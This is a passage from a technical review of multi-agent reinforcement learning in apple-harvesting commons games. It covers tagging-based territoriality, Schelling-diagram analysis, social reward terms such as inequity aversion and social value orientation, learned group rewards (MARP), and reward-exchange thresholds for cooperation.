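Later researchers explain the recovery in different ways. Caftory and colleagues write that agents adopt more sustainable harvesting strategies, balancing immediate reward against preservation. *Gossip Agents* (2026), which studies reputation in the same game, attributes the recovery to agents excluding competitors, not to voluntary restraint. A comparison in the 2017 paper supports the second explanation. When Perolat and colleagues repeated the training with the beam disabled, the agents' final sustainability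 was considerably lower, and they often ran out of apples before the end of the episode. If the agents had learned to hold back to protect later harvests, losing the beam should have made much less difference.

The exact timing of the phases is less reliable. One of the NIPS referees asked how many runs the training curves averaged over, and the number isn't in the published caption.

### Territory and inequality

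Perolat and colleagues also tested what happens when only one of the twelve agents can fire the beam. That agent learned to occupy a small part of the map and drive the others away. It kept a healthy stock of apples there and ate more than any other agent. The other eleven roamed the rest of the map and generally stripped it of apples.

An agent trained only on its own harvest can learn restraint in a group if it can keep the benefit. Inside its territory, the armed agent was in nearly the same position as an agent alone on a map, because an apple it left would still be there later, along with whatever had grown around it. The unarmed agents had the same training reward and learning method, but they could not count on finding the apples they left.

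In another experiment all twelve agents could tag, and the researchers varied how easy it was to defend a territory. They built four maps:

| Map | Lasting advantage for the first agent to do well? |
|---|---|
| Walled regions with one entrance each | No, the advantage faded |
| The same, but with denser apples in one region | Yes |
| Walled regions with three entrances each | No advantage |
| No interior walls | No advantage |

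Inequality was highest where territories were easiest to defend. The first agent to learn to keep others out could take most of the apples for a long time. On the map with one especially rich region, the others never caught up. Apples grow back faster where they are dense, so whoever held that region could count on a larger harvest.

All twelve agents started with the same abilities, learning rule and training reward. The inequality between them depended on which agent happened to learn first, and the walls determined how large an advantage that gave it.

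### Why everyone tags

To test whether the agents would have been better off with less tagging, Perolat and colleagues treated each learned policy as a single choice, to tag or not to tag, and measured what agents earned in groups with different numbers of taggers. They plotted the results in a Schelling diagram, a graph that the economist Thomas Schelling used for choices whose payoff depends on how many other people make them.

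The horizontal axis of the diagram shows how many of the other agents don't tag. One curve gives the return of an agent that tags, and another gives the return of an agent that doesn't. If the tagging curve is higher at every point, an agent does better by tagging, no matter what the others do. A third curve gives the average return of the group, which may peak at a quite different point on the axis.

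The pattern late in training, after 3,000 episodes, resembled the one in this table, whose numbers are invented to make the arithmetic easy:

| Other agents that don't tag | Return from tagging | Return from not tagging |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 8 |
| 6 | 20 | 12 |
| 7 | 22 | 11 |

In a group of five taggers and seven non-taggers, each tagger faces seven others that don't tag and earns 22, while each non-tagger faces six and earns 12. The average is about 16. But a non-tagger that switches to tagging earns 20 instead of 12, so the mixed group doesn't last. Non-taggers continue to gain by switching until all twelve agents tag and each earns 10. No agent then gains by switching back, because a lone non-tagger would earn only 8.

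In the real diagram too, tagging gave a higher return at every point, so the Nash equilibrium was for everyone to tag. The group's average return peaked with seven non-taggers, although one referee thought the curve was higher at six. Either way, the group did best with some tagging, since a moderate amount keeps the number of harvesters down.

The incentives changed during training. After 500 episodes, an agent that gave up tagging lowered the returns of both taggers and non-taggers. After 3,000 episodes, once more than five agents had given up tagging, each additional agent that did so raised the returns of the remaining taggers and lowered those of the non-taggers. The taggers probably gained because fewer rivals could tag them back.

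The game thus contains a second social dilemma. Agents that have found a way to relieve the pressure on the apples then overuse it too, for the same reason they overused the apples. Researchers still commonly use Schelling diagrams to check whether a game is a social dilemma, and *OpenSocialJax* (2026) uses them to confirm that a new harvesting environment is one.

### Does exclusion count as a solution?

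Perolat and colleagues present the recovery as a sign that trial-and-error learning can be a powerful way to use a resource sustainably. Their agents can't bargain, build consensus or appeal to officials, yet the apples don't run out. The researchers also point out that people have formed territories in similar circumstances. Lobster fishers have divided up their fishing grounds, and participants in a laboratory version of the game often split the resource into separate areas.

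Territories in real fisheries resemble the clear boundaries that Ostrom found in long-lived arrangements. But her groups generally used boundaries to decide who belonged, and the members then shared the resource under rules they had helped to make. In the commons game, one agent holds an area by force and the others get what is left. This is closer to private property, as Perolat and colleagues acknowledge, and the owner is whoever seizes the area first.

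The beam also makes it easy to keep others away, which is normally hard with a common-pool resource. An agent needs only a few steps to aim, no one gets injured or loses equipment, and a tagged agent returns after 25 steps. When the agents defend territories, they partly escape the commons problem because they no longer fully share the resource. This may not be possible where exclusion is difficult or impossible, as with fish that migrate over long distances. The run without the beam, in which the agents kept running out of apples, is the better guide to such cases.

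After thousands of episodes of training, the group ate only slightly more than when its members moved at random. The agents had recovered their earlier losses in efficiency and sustainability, but they were in constant conflict, and where territories were easy to defend, a few agents took most of the apples.

In the 2017 experiments, agents that learned by ordinary trial and error overharvested whenever they could not keep one another out. This does not show that agents without concern for others cannot learn restraint, because these agents had severe handicaps. Each chose its action from what it could see at that moment, with no memory of earlier steps, and all other agents looked the same to it. It therefore could not hold back on condition that a particular neighbour did too, or retaliate against one that had stopped holding back, which ruled out strategies like grim trigger.

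### Later versions and recent results

Leibo and colleagues included three versions of the game in Melting Pot, a collection of multi-agent games that tests how well agents cope with unfamiliar partners after training. In Commons Harvest: Open, sixteen agents share a map with no rooms to defend. In the Closed version, the apples are in rooms that a single agent can defend, so a difficult group problem becomes several easier single-agent problems. In the Partnership version, defending a room takes two agents, and each has to rely on the other to guard the entrance and not to overharvest.

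Apples regrow more slowly in Melting Pot. An empty spot's chance of regrowing an apple each step is 0.025 with three or more apples nearby, 0.005 with two, 0.001 with one and 0 with none. In the plus-shaped patch, a single remaining apple would produce only 0.004 new apples per step, worth 0.4 at a γ of 0.99, so even an agent alone with the patch would do better to eat it. The agent should still stop at three apples, because taking one of those would destroy growth worth 3.5. Agents in this version therefore have to start holding back earlier.

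Keeping others out is now part of the expected solution in some of these games. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) describes exclusion as important in a test where trained agents have to defend their room against intruders that harvest unsustainably. Agents on the open map have no such protection. For each test, Leibo and colleagues also trained an agent directly on the test situation, using only its own reward, to estimate the best achievable score. On the open map, these agents fell short of the best achievable score, which they attribute to selfish behaviour in a game that requires cooperation.

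Newer learning methods have not removed the problem. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) trained seven self-interested agents with proximal policy optimisation (PPO). This widely used method adjusts an agent's behaviour directly in small steps instead of estimating the value of every action. The group ate 211 apples per episode, and the average apple was eaten at step 46 of 1,000. If the agents ate at a steady rate, the apples were gone by about step 90.

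The collapse affected the agents very evenly. They ate about 30 apples each, and the one that ate least still got about 28. Equality is easy to achieve in this game when no agent can hold on to anything. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) reports a similar combination for another kind of self-interested learner, with high equality and hardly any apples left at the end of an episode.

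Mohamed and colleagues' version replaces the original time-out beam with a fine, which subtracts 1 from the shooter's reward and 50 from the target's. This may matter because agents can no longer reduce the harvesting of apples by putting one another in time-out. But the learning method also matters, because Caftory and colleagues kept the time-out beam and saw the recovery with the original Q-learning method, in a single run, but not with PPO.

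Mohamed and colleagues also trained a control group whose members received an extra reward based on their own recent harvest. This changed the scale of their rewards but gave them no information about the others and no incentive to help them. The group ate 302 apples, at step 108 on average, compared with 211 apples at step 46 without the extra reward. Step 108 is still early in a 1,000-step episode, but some of the improvement researchers see when they add a social term to the reward could come from the change in scale.

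## Which changes to the reward function make agents hold back?

Mohamed and colleagues' control group ate more apples merely because the scale of its rewards changed, so a social term has to improve on that result before researchers can credit it with producing restraint. In the apple game, researchers have tried terms that make agents dislike inequality, give each agent a target share of the income, or replace the agent's own reward with one learned from how well the whole group did. Many of these terms raised the number of apples a group ate in the setting researchers had tuned them for. They also led to unintended failures, including groups that ruined themselves with fines and groups in which one agent ate nearly everything.

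### A penalty for being ahead

In 1999 the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed that many people dislike earning less than others and also, usually less strongly, dislike earning more. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, turned this idea into a training reward for agent i in a group of N:

Ri = ri − α/(N − 1) × sum of max(ej − ei, 0) − β/(N − 1) × sum of max(ei − ej, 0)

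Here ri is what the agent has just earned, and both sums run over the other agents j. The first penalty, with weight α, applies when others are ahead. The second, with weight β, applies when the agent itself is ahead. (The published equation mixes up the indices in the last term. Mohamed and colleagues use the form above.)

The comparison uses a running score e because agents rarely eat at the same step:

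new e = γλ × old e + reward now

The setting λ controls how quickly past rewards fade. If γλ is 0.95, for example, an apple adds 1 to the score at first, but only 0.60 of it remains after ten steps and 0.08 after fifty.

A plus-shaped patch of five sites with one apple left shows how this changes the choice to eat a scarce apple. In Hughes and colleagues' version of Harvest, an empty site with one apple nearby has a 0.005 chance of growing an apple each step, so the four empty sites produce an average of 0.02 apples per step. At a γ of 0.99, that growth is worth 2.0 in discounted future reward. If five agents share it equally, a selfish agent that eats the last apple gains 1 and loses its 0.4 share.

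With a β of 0.05, the agent is penalized for eating the apple. If all five agents were level and the other four eat nothing for a while, the penalty is 0.05 in the first step, slightly less in each step after that, and about 0.84 in total after discounting. The apple is then worth only 0.16 to the agent, less than the 0.4 it would lose by eating it, so it does better to leave the apple alone.

But the penalty depends on the agent's lead, not on the state of the patch. An apple from a full patch incurs the same 0.84 penalty. Even taking the last apple isn't penalized if the other agents are eating just as fast, so five agents can strip the map together at an equal pace. In the collapse that Mohamed and colleagues observed among selfish agents, all seven ended with similar harvests, an outcome that this term fails to discourage.

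Hughes and colleagues trained groups of five agents with A3C, an actor-critic method that learns from many copies of the game at once. Each agent saw a small window of the map and everyone's running score. When all five disliked being ahead, they did only slightly better than selfish agents. The researchers explain that the penalty for being ahead is a noisy guide to sustainable behaviour because it depends on the apples' exact positions, which change quickly. The penalty worked much better in their other game, Cleanup, where apples grow only if some agents spend time cleaning a river. An agent that is ahead there can reduce its penalty by cleaning, which lets the others eat.

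### Why dislike of being behind works better

The opposite penalty, for earning less than others, had a much larger effect in Harvest. One agent with this penalty was enough to make a group of five sustainable. The penalty worked by giving that agent a reason to punish others, not by stopping it from eating scarce apples.

This version of the game has the fining beam, which takes 1 from the shooter's reward and 50 from the target's per hit. A selfish agent gains little from firing, but an agent with an α of 5, the value that gave Hughes and colleagues their best results, can gain more. Suppose one rival leads by g apples and the other three are level with the agent. The agent loses 1.25g per step. Fining the rival removes that loss, but the shot puts the agent one behind the other three, so it loses 3.75 per step instead. Firing is therefore a net gain once the rival leads by slightly more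 than three apples.

The fine outweighs the reward from fifty apples, so a scarce apple is not worth eating if it raises the target's chance of a fine by more than 2 percentage points. A target with a completely selfish reward can still learn this, so one punisher can change a whole group. An agent whose reward drops when it is ahead of others changes only its own behaviour. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that agents of this second kind are easy to exploit, and that they cooperate only in groups with few or no other kinds of agent.

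The timing of these penalties also matters. When Hughes and colleagues delayed the penalty for being behind, agents in Harvest no longer learned useful policing. The harm from overharvesting appears much later, when the patch has failed to regrow, and by then an agent can hardly tell which apple caused it. A penalty that arrives while a rival is overeating prompts the agent to fine the rival at the right moment, and the fine gives the rival an immediate loss to learn from. In Cleanup, delaying the penalty for being ahead also removed its benefit. These results support the view that much of the benefit comes from making a distant loss easier to learn from, and that a preference for fairness may be only one way to do this.

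The order in which agents learn behaviors may also matter. Hughes and colleagues argue that policing can emerge in Harvest because agents learn to overharvest early, so there is already overharvesting to punish. The same penalty did not help in Cleanup, where a fine does not make cleaning more attractive.

When agents police each other, each successful fine subtracts 51 from the group's total reward, and no agent receives what is lost. A group that eats 500 apples and issues ten fines ends up with a total of −10. Hughes and colleagues found that fines greatly reduced the groups' total reward, although the groups ate more apples and ate them later. They compare this to laboratory experiments in which people also spend heavily on punishment.

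They also tested the agents in a two-player game in which one player starts with twice as many apples as the other. The poorer player can press a button that destroys the richer player's uneaten apples, but gains nothing by doing so. Agents penalized for being behind pressed it. The reward has no term for preserving apples, but in Harvest the same penalty happens to protect them because the agents that get ahead are often those that overharvest.

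### When the comparison goes wrong

Later tests have been less favourable. Mohamed and colleagues trained seven PPO agents with Hughes and colleagues' reward in Commons Harvest, and the group's average return was −1,935 per episode. Only fines can produce such a loss. The 95% interval was ±4,576 over eight runs, so the average is a poor guide to a typical run. The two figures would fit one run losing about 15,500 per episode, equal to about 300 fines, and the other seven ending near zero. Mohamed and colleagues report that the agents either almost stopped harvesting or fired at one another.

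The 2018 and 2026 experiments differ in learning method, group size, map and how much the agents can see, so the failure doesn't show the original result was wrong. But Mohamed and colleagues searched for good settings of α and β before the test, and the reward still did not carry over. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* also found that inequity-averse agents did slightly worse than selfish ones in a two-agent version of Harvest, with 0.43 apples per step against 0.49.

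Rewards that compare raw catches can also encourage overfishing when agents are unequal. If a large boat catches 10 when it fishes with restraint and a small one catches 5, such a reward penalises the large boat for being ahead and the small one for being behind, even though both are cooperating. The small boat can then reduce its penalty by overfishing. Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness over Equality*, show that this can happen both with inequity aversion and with rewards that set a target for the division of income.

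Their remedy is to compare each agent with its own record before comparing it with others:

adjusted e = (e now − lowest e so far) / (highest e so far − lowest e so far)

If two boats are each halfway between their own worst and best results, both score 0.5 and neither is penalized. Demir and colleagues also gave greater social weight to agents with more influence on the environment, and let agents use feedback from nearby agents instead of everyone's rewards. With these changes, cooperation emerged faster in unequal versions of standard games. However, the scores depend on each agent's past experience. An agent that has never had a good harvest will treat a poor one as its best possible result, so two agents with equal scores may not be showing equal restraint.

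### A target for the division of income

Instead of penalising every gap, a designer can tell an agent what division to aim for. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, took this idea from social value orientation, a psychological measure of how people weigh their own outcomes against those of others. They express the current division as an angle:

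θ = arctan(average reward of the others / own reward)

The angle is 0° if the agent gets everything, 45° if it gets as much as the average of the others, and 90° if only the others get anything. Each agent has a target angle, and its training reward is

R = r − w × |target − θ|

where w sets how much the target matters. As in inequity aversion, the calculation uses smoothed rewards.

Suppose an agent and the average of the others both have a score of 4, so the angle is 45°. If the agent eats another apple, its score rises to 5 and the angle falls to 38.7°. The effect on its distance from the target depends on what the target is:

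| Target | Distance before eating | Distance after eating |
|---|---|---|
| 0° (individualistic) | 45° | 38.7° |
| 45° (prosocial) | 0° | 6.3° |
| 90° (altruistic) | 45° | 51.3° |

The prosocial agent has a reason to wait until the others catch up, while the altruistic agent has a reason to leave any apple, even when apples are plentiful. The individualistic agent gets a bonus for pulling ahead, and its penalty also shrinks if the others earn less. If McKee and colleagues used the same w for these agents as for the rest, their "selfish" comparison group was somewhat competitive. That could make the other targets look better than they would in a comparison with ordinary selfish agents.

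An angle also doesn't show how much the agents eat. Five agents that eat 30 apples each are all at 45°, and so are five that eat 300 each. A prosocial target therefore rules out some ways of getting more than the other agents, but agents can meet it whether the orchard is full or bare.

### HarvestPatch, and the trouble with altruists

McKee and colleagues tested these rewards in HarvestPatch, a version of Harvest that divides the apples into separate patches. Each apple helps others regrow only within its own patch. McKee and colleagues call the last apple in a patch "endangered". A group can harvest indefinitely if nobody eats endangered apples, which gives researchers a direct way to measure restraint.

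They trained populations of 30 agents and drew five at a time to play each episode. In uniform populations every agent had the same target. In mixed populations the targets varied around a mean, with a standard deviation between about 6° and 11°. The results were:

| Population | Mean target | Total return | Equality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0° | 588 | 0.90 |
| Uniform | 45° | 666 | 0.97 |
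| Uniform | 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 |
| Mixed | 15° | 553 | 0.90 |
| Mixed | 30° | 659 | 0.94 |
| Mixed | 45° | 764 | 0.95 |
| Mixed | 60° | 861 | 0.91 |
| Mixed | 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 |

The uniform prosocial populations show the weakness of the angle, because they divided the apples almost evenly but produced little more than the individualistic ones. The altruistic populations produced by far the most, but a few agents ate most of the apples. Some agents have to eat the apples even when every agent is rewarded for favouring the others. McKee and colleagues found that most agents settled into supporting the group while a small number specialised in collecting the reward, against their own targets.

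Since a high total can hide such inequality, they also compared median returns, which were 27.8 in mixed populations and 15.8 in uniform ones. Those medians pool all the targets, so they are weaker evidence for mixing than they seem. The totals in the table appear to cover all 30 agents, because otherwise they would not fit the medians. If so, an individualistic agent averaged about 20 and a prosocial one about 22, both well above 15.8, so the altruistic populations must have pulled the uniform median down. With the mean target held at 45°, mixed populations produced a total of 764 and uniform ones 666, but the mixed results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 236. There is better evidence that a strong average concern for others, with some variation between agents, avoids much of the inequality of uniform altruism.

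McKee and colleagues then examined one of their successful mixed populations over 100 episodes. Agents with higher targets left more endangered apples uneaten. They also kept farther from the others, which helps because several agents in one patch can empty it before any of them can react. They learned to protect the resource in these ways even though their reward depended only on income. Agents still tended to end up with a more selfish division of income than their targets specified.

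The weight w needed tuning. The best value for altruistic agents was 0.2 in HarvestPatch and 0.1 in Cleanup, although the two games have the same length, group size and reward for an apple. A designer setting up such agents for a new fishery would have no obvious way to find the right value without trying several, and a failed trial in a real fishery could destroy the stock.

### Looking ahead instead of back

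Running scores record what agents have already earned. When an agent eats the last apple in a patch, the score registers the apple but not the growth that the others will never see. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference*, posted in 2026 but written for a 2022 conference, replaces past income with each agent's future return. For two agents the reward has the form

u = (a × own return^ρ + (1 − a) × other's return^ρ)^(1/ρ)

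The weight a sets how selfish the agent is, and a lower ρ makes equality count for more in its reward. When ρ is 1, the formula is a weighted average.

In that simple case with a at 0.3, suppose two agents share the earlier patch, whose last apple supports growth worth 2.0. If they would split the growth equally, the one that eats the apple gains 1 and loses about 1, so its own harvest gives it almost no reason to leave the apple. The other agent loses 1, which at weight 0.7 reduces the eater's training reward by 0.7 and makes leaving the apple the better choice. Unlike a comparison of past harvests, this reward makes scarce apples less attractive than plentiful ones, because eating a scarce apple does more damage to the other agent's future harvest.

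The two agents produced 0.72 apples per step, compared with 0.49 for selfish agents and 0.58 for agents that each maximised the average reward. Their harvest was also steady throughout the episode. However, the Harvest comparison used one random seed for every method, and a game with only two agents is an easy test. In *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025), purely selfish learners maintained good outcomes in Commons Harvest with two, three or four players in all five runs.

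In a further experiment with five agents, varying the preference for equality made no significant difference over most of the range, and even an extreme setting did not fully prevent the decline. Concern for the other agent's future seems to explain most of the reward's effect in Harvest. The reward also needed a different ρ in each game, 0.6 in Harvest and 0.2 in Cleanup.

### A side-by-side test

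Mohamed and colleagues ran the most direct comparison of these ideas in Commons Harvest. They searched 40 settings on three training runs, then trained the chosen ones from scratch on eight new runs. They tested inequity aversion, a benevolent reward, and a linear version of social value orientation. The benevolent reward adds a multiple of the others' average running score to the agent's own reward. The linear version of social value orientation adds a weighted sum of the agent's own score and that average. It has no target angle, so its results don't directly test McKee and colleagues' formula.

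Mohamed and colleagues also reported Nash welfare, a geometric mean of the agents' returns. It equals the ordinary average when all returns are equal and drops sharply when some agents get almost nothing.

| Training reward | Group return | Average step at which apples are eaten | Poorest agent | Nash welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own harvest only | 211 | 46 | 27.9 | 30.1 |
| Own harvest, rescaled (control) | 302 | 108 | 31.2 | 42.0 |
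| Benevolence | 657 | 195 | 0.6 | 5.6 |
| Linear social value orientation | 744 | 349 | 3.2 | 26.5 |
| Inequity aversion | −1,935 | 88 | −771 | 0.2 |

Benevolence and the linear reward made the apples last much longer, and the change in scale cannot explain all of that, because the control group ate fewer than half as many apples. But one benevolent agent ate about 560 of the group's 657 apples. Much as in McKee and colleagues' altruistic populations, most agents held back, and the one that didn't had little competition. The owner of any of the other six agents would have been better off with a selfish group, in which even the poorest agent got about 28 apples.

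The ranking therefore depends on the purpose. In this table, the linear reward is best for keeping the stock alive, while the control, which has no social term, is best for letting harvesters make a living.

All three social rewards use the other agents' actual rewards, which a real harvester could rarely observe. In Mohamed and colleagues' own method, each agent instead learns to predict its own reward from what it sees and does. It then applies that prediction to the other agents' observed behaviour to estimate what it would have earned in their place. The version that worked best in Harvest leaves the agent's reward unchanged and uses these estimates when adjusting its behaviour. If an agent strips a patch, its critic assigns a lower value to the other agents' positions, so stripping the patch receives less credit.

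Groups trained this way ate 416 apples, at step 195 on average. Their Nash welfare was 35.9, higher than selfish agents' but lower than the control's 42.0. The poorest agent got 8.5. The agents still need to see one another's observations and actions during training. Competing fishing firms might be as reluctant to share that information as their profits.

Group size limited all of these methods. With nine agents, every learner with a social term collapsed except one, and that one ate no more than selfish agents did in groups of seven. Mohamed and colleagues tuned the weights for each game and group size, so poorly chosen weights may not fully explain the collapses.

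### Learning the reward from group results

The formulas so far rest on a guess about which individual motive will produce a good group outcome. Caftory and colleagues instead derive individual rewards from judgments of the group outcome. In their method, Multi-Agent Reward Prediction (MARP), a judge compares complete episodes and picks the one that went better for the group. A neural network, the reward model, then learns to assign a reward to each action so that the better episode gets the higher total. The agents train on these predicted rewards instead of the usual reward of 1 per apple, and each agent sees only its own part of the map.

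If x and y are two episodes with total predicted rewards sx and sy, the model's probability that x is better is

P = exp(sx) / (exp(sx) + exp(sy))

Training adjusts the predictions to match the judge's choices and gives more weight to pairs with a large difference in quality. In the Joint-Episode variant, the totals cover all agents. In the Local-Trajectory variant, the model compares the records of single agents. Each record gets the verdict on its whole episode, so an agent that behaved well in a bad episode counts as a bad example.

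Caftory and colleagues illustrate the idea with apples that have no others nearby. If agents eat these lone apples in poor episodes and leave them in good ones, the model can learn to give a lower reward for eating them. Their Joint-Episode model learned to predict less reward for eating a lone apple than for eating one with apples on all four sides, although nobody had programmed it to account for regrowth.

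The efficiency objective doesn't require the model to learn this, however. Suppose the judge prefers whichever episode produced more apples:

| | Episode A | Episode B |
|---|---|---|
| Apples with others nearby | 30 | 20 |
| Lone apples | 0 | 5 |
| Total if every apple earns 1 | 30 | 25 |
| Total if lone apples earn 0 | 30 | 20 |

Both reward assignments rank the episodes correctly. The one that gives 1 for every apple gets every such comparison right because its total is the number of apples. It is also the ordinary selfish reward, under which PPO agents strip the map. Training somewhat favours the other assignment because it separates the episodes more widely, but the judge's verdicts alone are not enough to distinguish a reward that leads to restraint from one that leads to collapse. Caftory and colleagues do not claim that the model finds a unique or correct division of credit, and they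 rely on the agents' observed behaviour.

In groups of five agents, both variants avoided the collapse, and neither was consistently better. But the Local-Trajectory model's predictions did not differ significantly whether an agent ate a lone apple, ate one among several others or ate nothing. Learning to value scarce apples less therefore cannot fully explain the improvement, because that variant succeeded without clearly doing so.

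Changing the judge's criterion changed the results in the expected direction. When the Local-Trajectory variant optimised efficiency alone, equality steadily declined. When the judge instead ranked episodes by efficiency multiplied by equality, the groups at first collapsed further but eventually reached high equality. Caftory and colleagues report that adding equality, peace or sustainability to the objective always improved the added measure without reducing efficiency. The designer has to retrain the reward model for each new objective but doesn't need to devise a new formula.

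### Was it the reward or the memory?

The size of MARP's advantage depends on which selfish agents it is compared with. Caftory and colleagues' main baseline, PPO, stayed in the collapsed state across a range of settings and after prolonged training. Their single run with a deep Q-network recovered, probably through time-outs, but needed far more training.

Caftory and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the two methods differ because of how long they keep past experience. PPO learns from recent play and then discards it, so once every episode ends with no apples left, the agents no longer meet the conditions in which restraint would increase their reward. A deep Q-network stores past experience and can go on learning from episodes with plenty of apples.

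If it is right, it also complicates the case for the learned reward. MARP trains its reward model from a store of up to 5,000 episodes, so it too retains examples from before the collapse, and some of its success could come from those examples rather than from the group objective. A useful control would give PPO agents the same store of episodes and a model that predicts only their own harvest. Without this control, the experiment shows that MARP as a whole beats ordinary PPO, but not which part of it makes agents hold back.

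The test conditions were also unusually favourable. Caftory and colleagues tested MARP only in Harvest, with identical agents that used the same reward model. Their judge was a program that calculated the chosen measure without error. Human judges would disagree and change their minds, and a verdict on a whole episode could easily miss a brief action with lasting consequences. Caftory and colleagues therefore call the work a proof of concept.

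Because the agents shared one reward model, the experiment did not include a harvester that kept its ordinary selfish reward. Such an agent could eat the apples that the others had learned to leave. The reward model does not directly prevent this, because it changes the behaviour only of agents that train on it. An owner deciding whether to adopt MARP would therefore need to know who else planned to adopt it.

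## How much reward must agents share before restraint pays?

An owner who trains an agent to hold back loses out if rival owners don't do the same. The owners could instead agree to pool part of what their agents earn. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, call the simplest agreement of this kind reward exchange. Each agent keeps a share s of its reward and divides the rest equally among the others. In a group of n, agent i ends up with

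R′i = s × Ri + (1 − s)/(n − 1) × (sum of the other agents' rewards)

The exchange redistributes rewards without adding any. If s is 1, agents keep all of their own rewards. If s is 1/n, everyone gets an equal part of the total, so each agent does best by making the total as large as possible. The self-interest level, s*, is the largest share of their own rewards that agents can keep while each still prefers to cooperate whatever the others do. In a social dilemma, s* is at least 1/n. A high s* means that a little sharing is enough to make each agent prefer cooperation.

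### The threshold for two users

In the two-user game with harvests of 3 or 4, a greedy user facing a restrained one earns 20 to the other's 15. After the exchange, a user ends up with:

| | The other takes 3 | The other takes 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Take 3 | 18 | 20 − 5s |
| Take 4 | 15 + 5s | 16 |

Against a restrained partner, taking 4 yields 20s + 15(1 − s), or 15 + 5s. That is no better than 18 if s is at most 0.6. Against a partner who takes 4, restraint yields 15s + 20(1 − s), or 20 − 5s, which is at least 16 if s is at most 0.8. Restraint has to pay in both cases, so the self-interest level is 0.6, and each user must hand over at least 40% of its earnings. (The definition asks for a strict preference, and at exactly 0.6 the two choices tie at 18, so strictly speaking s has to be slightly lower.)

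With slightly less sharing than this, at s = 0.7, a user does better to take 4 if the other takes 3, and 3 if the other takes 4. In the stable outcome, one user takes 4 and gets 18.5, while the other takes 3 and gets 16.5. Both get more than the 16 they would get without sharing, but each would rather be the one taking 4.

The sharp threshold also depends on allowing only two harvests. If users can take any amount, each of n users settles on 12s/(1 + ns), and their joint earnings rise gradually as they share more:

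| Share kept | Joint earnings, 2 users | Joint earnings, 11 users |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 11 |
| 0.8 | 34.1 | 13.2 |
| 0.6 | 35.7 | 16.5 |
| 0.5 | 36 | 18.7 |

The maximum is 36 for both the group of two users and the group of eleven. If users hand over 20% of their earnings, the group of two recovers about half of what they lose by acting selfishly, while the group of eleven recovers less than a tenth. The eleven users reach 36 only by keeping just an eleventh of their own earnings.

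### Why large groups have to share more

Willis and colleagues derive the effect of group size for a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating costs an agent d and gives the others c between them. An agent that keeps a share s feels only s × d of the cost. It gets back (1 − s)/(n − 1) of the benefit. Cooperation therefore pays if

s < c / (c + d(n − 1))

With c = 3 and d = 1, the threshold is 0.75 for two agents, 0.6 for three and 0.33 for seven, and it approaches zero as the group grows.

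Agents can sometimes avoid this by choosing whom to pay. If they form a ring in which each one's cooperation helps a single neighbour, each needs to pay only the neighbour whose cooperation helps it, and 0.75 is enough for any number of agents. If everyone affects everyone but the effect halves with each step around the ring, the threshold falls no lower than 0.43. I doubt that choosing whom to pay helps much with a single well-mixed fish stock, where each boat's catch affects all the others about equally. It might help with shellfish beds or wells, where the damage is mostly local.

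### Estimating the threshold by training

Nobody can list the payoffs of every policy in a game like Harvest, so the same four researchers estimated the threshold by training agents. In *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, they used three Melting Pot games and the following procedure:

1. Train one selfish agent alone, then add selfish agents one at a time until the group is complete.
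2. Introduce reward exchange and lower s in nine steps, continuing to train the same agents for 9,000 episodes at each step.
3. Find the s with the highest average group reward over five runs. The estimate of s* is the largest s whose average is not statistically worse than that.

Starting with selfish agents makes the test harder to pass. If agents that have already learned to overharvest still learn to cooperate at some value of s, there is probably no selfish outcome left for them to get stuck in. The test is still weaker than the definition, which requires cooperation to be the more rewarding choice whatever the other agents do.

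In Commons Harvest, seven selfish agents stripped the map. The results near the threshold were:

| Share kept | Average group harvest | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.46 | 208 | 231 |
| 0.33 | 295 | 171 |
| 0.29 | 540 | 45 |
| 0.25 | 510 | 48 |
| 0.22 | 524 | 30 |

The estimated threshold is between 0.29 and 0.33. At 0.29, an agent keeps 29% of its harvest and gives about 12% to each of the six others, so an apple it eats is worth two and a half times as much to it as one that a particular neighbour eats. The wide spread of results above the threshold suggests that some runs recovered there and others didn't.

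For Clean Up, the Melting Pot version of the river-cleaning game, the estimate is between 0.25 and 0.29. This estimate is less certain because it depends on the cut-off for statistical significance. The group reward at 0.29 was lower than the best with a p-value of 0.06, which is significant at the researchers' cut-off of 0.1. With the more usual cut-off of 0.05, the estimate would have been 0.29 or slightly higher.

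To check that these games were real social dilemmas, the researchers mixed agents trained selfishly with agents trained at the threshold and drew Schelling diagrams. In Commons Harvest, every additional cooperator raised the group's total, but each agent earned more by defecting, no matter how many others cooperated. Clean Up was also a social dilemma.

In the third game, Externality Mushrooms, sharing rewards slightly reduced the group's income. Eating green mushrooms can serve an agent's own interest there, even though a red one gives 1 to the agent that eats it and a green one gives 2 divided among all five agents. Eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow, so an agent that eats green ones benefits later when others eat the new growth. Selfish agents trained in gradually growing groups learned this, while those that started in a full group mostly ate red ones and earned less.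 Their poor result came from a failure to learn, and there was little conflict of interest for sharing rewards to remove.

### How agents behaved at the threshold

Selfish agents in Commons Harvest typically ate the last apple in a patch, while agents trained at the threshold were more restrained. In Clean Up, they started cleaning at lower pollution levels than selfish agents did. In one recorded group, three selfish agents cleaned the river until apples appeared, then left to eat them. After training with reward exchange, one agent cleaned full time and ate nothing, and its reward came from its share of the others' harvest. If each agent keeps a quarter of its reward and the other six eat equally, the cleaner receives 12.5% of the total and each of the others 14.6%.

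The "cooperative" standard was modest, however. It was what a group of learners achieves when all share rewards equally. In Commons Harvest, a single agent alone on the map collected more than all seven did together, so the group would have had more to split if six agents had stayed idle in an empty corner.

The threshold also depends on what agents have learned before. In a further experiment, the researchers put together agents that had only played alone. These agents became cooperative at the estimated level, and did so more slowly when they kept somewhat more of their reward. A group that already overharvests may therefore need to share more than one that starts afresh. In both games, the best results came at the threshold rather than with equal sharing. The researchers suggest that an agent learns the effects of its own actions more easily when it keeps more of the reward.

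### Why a transfer is not a change of preference

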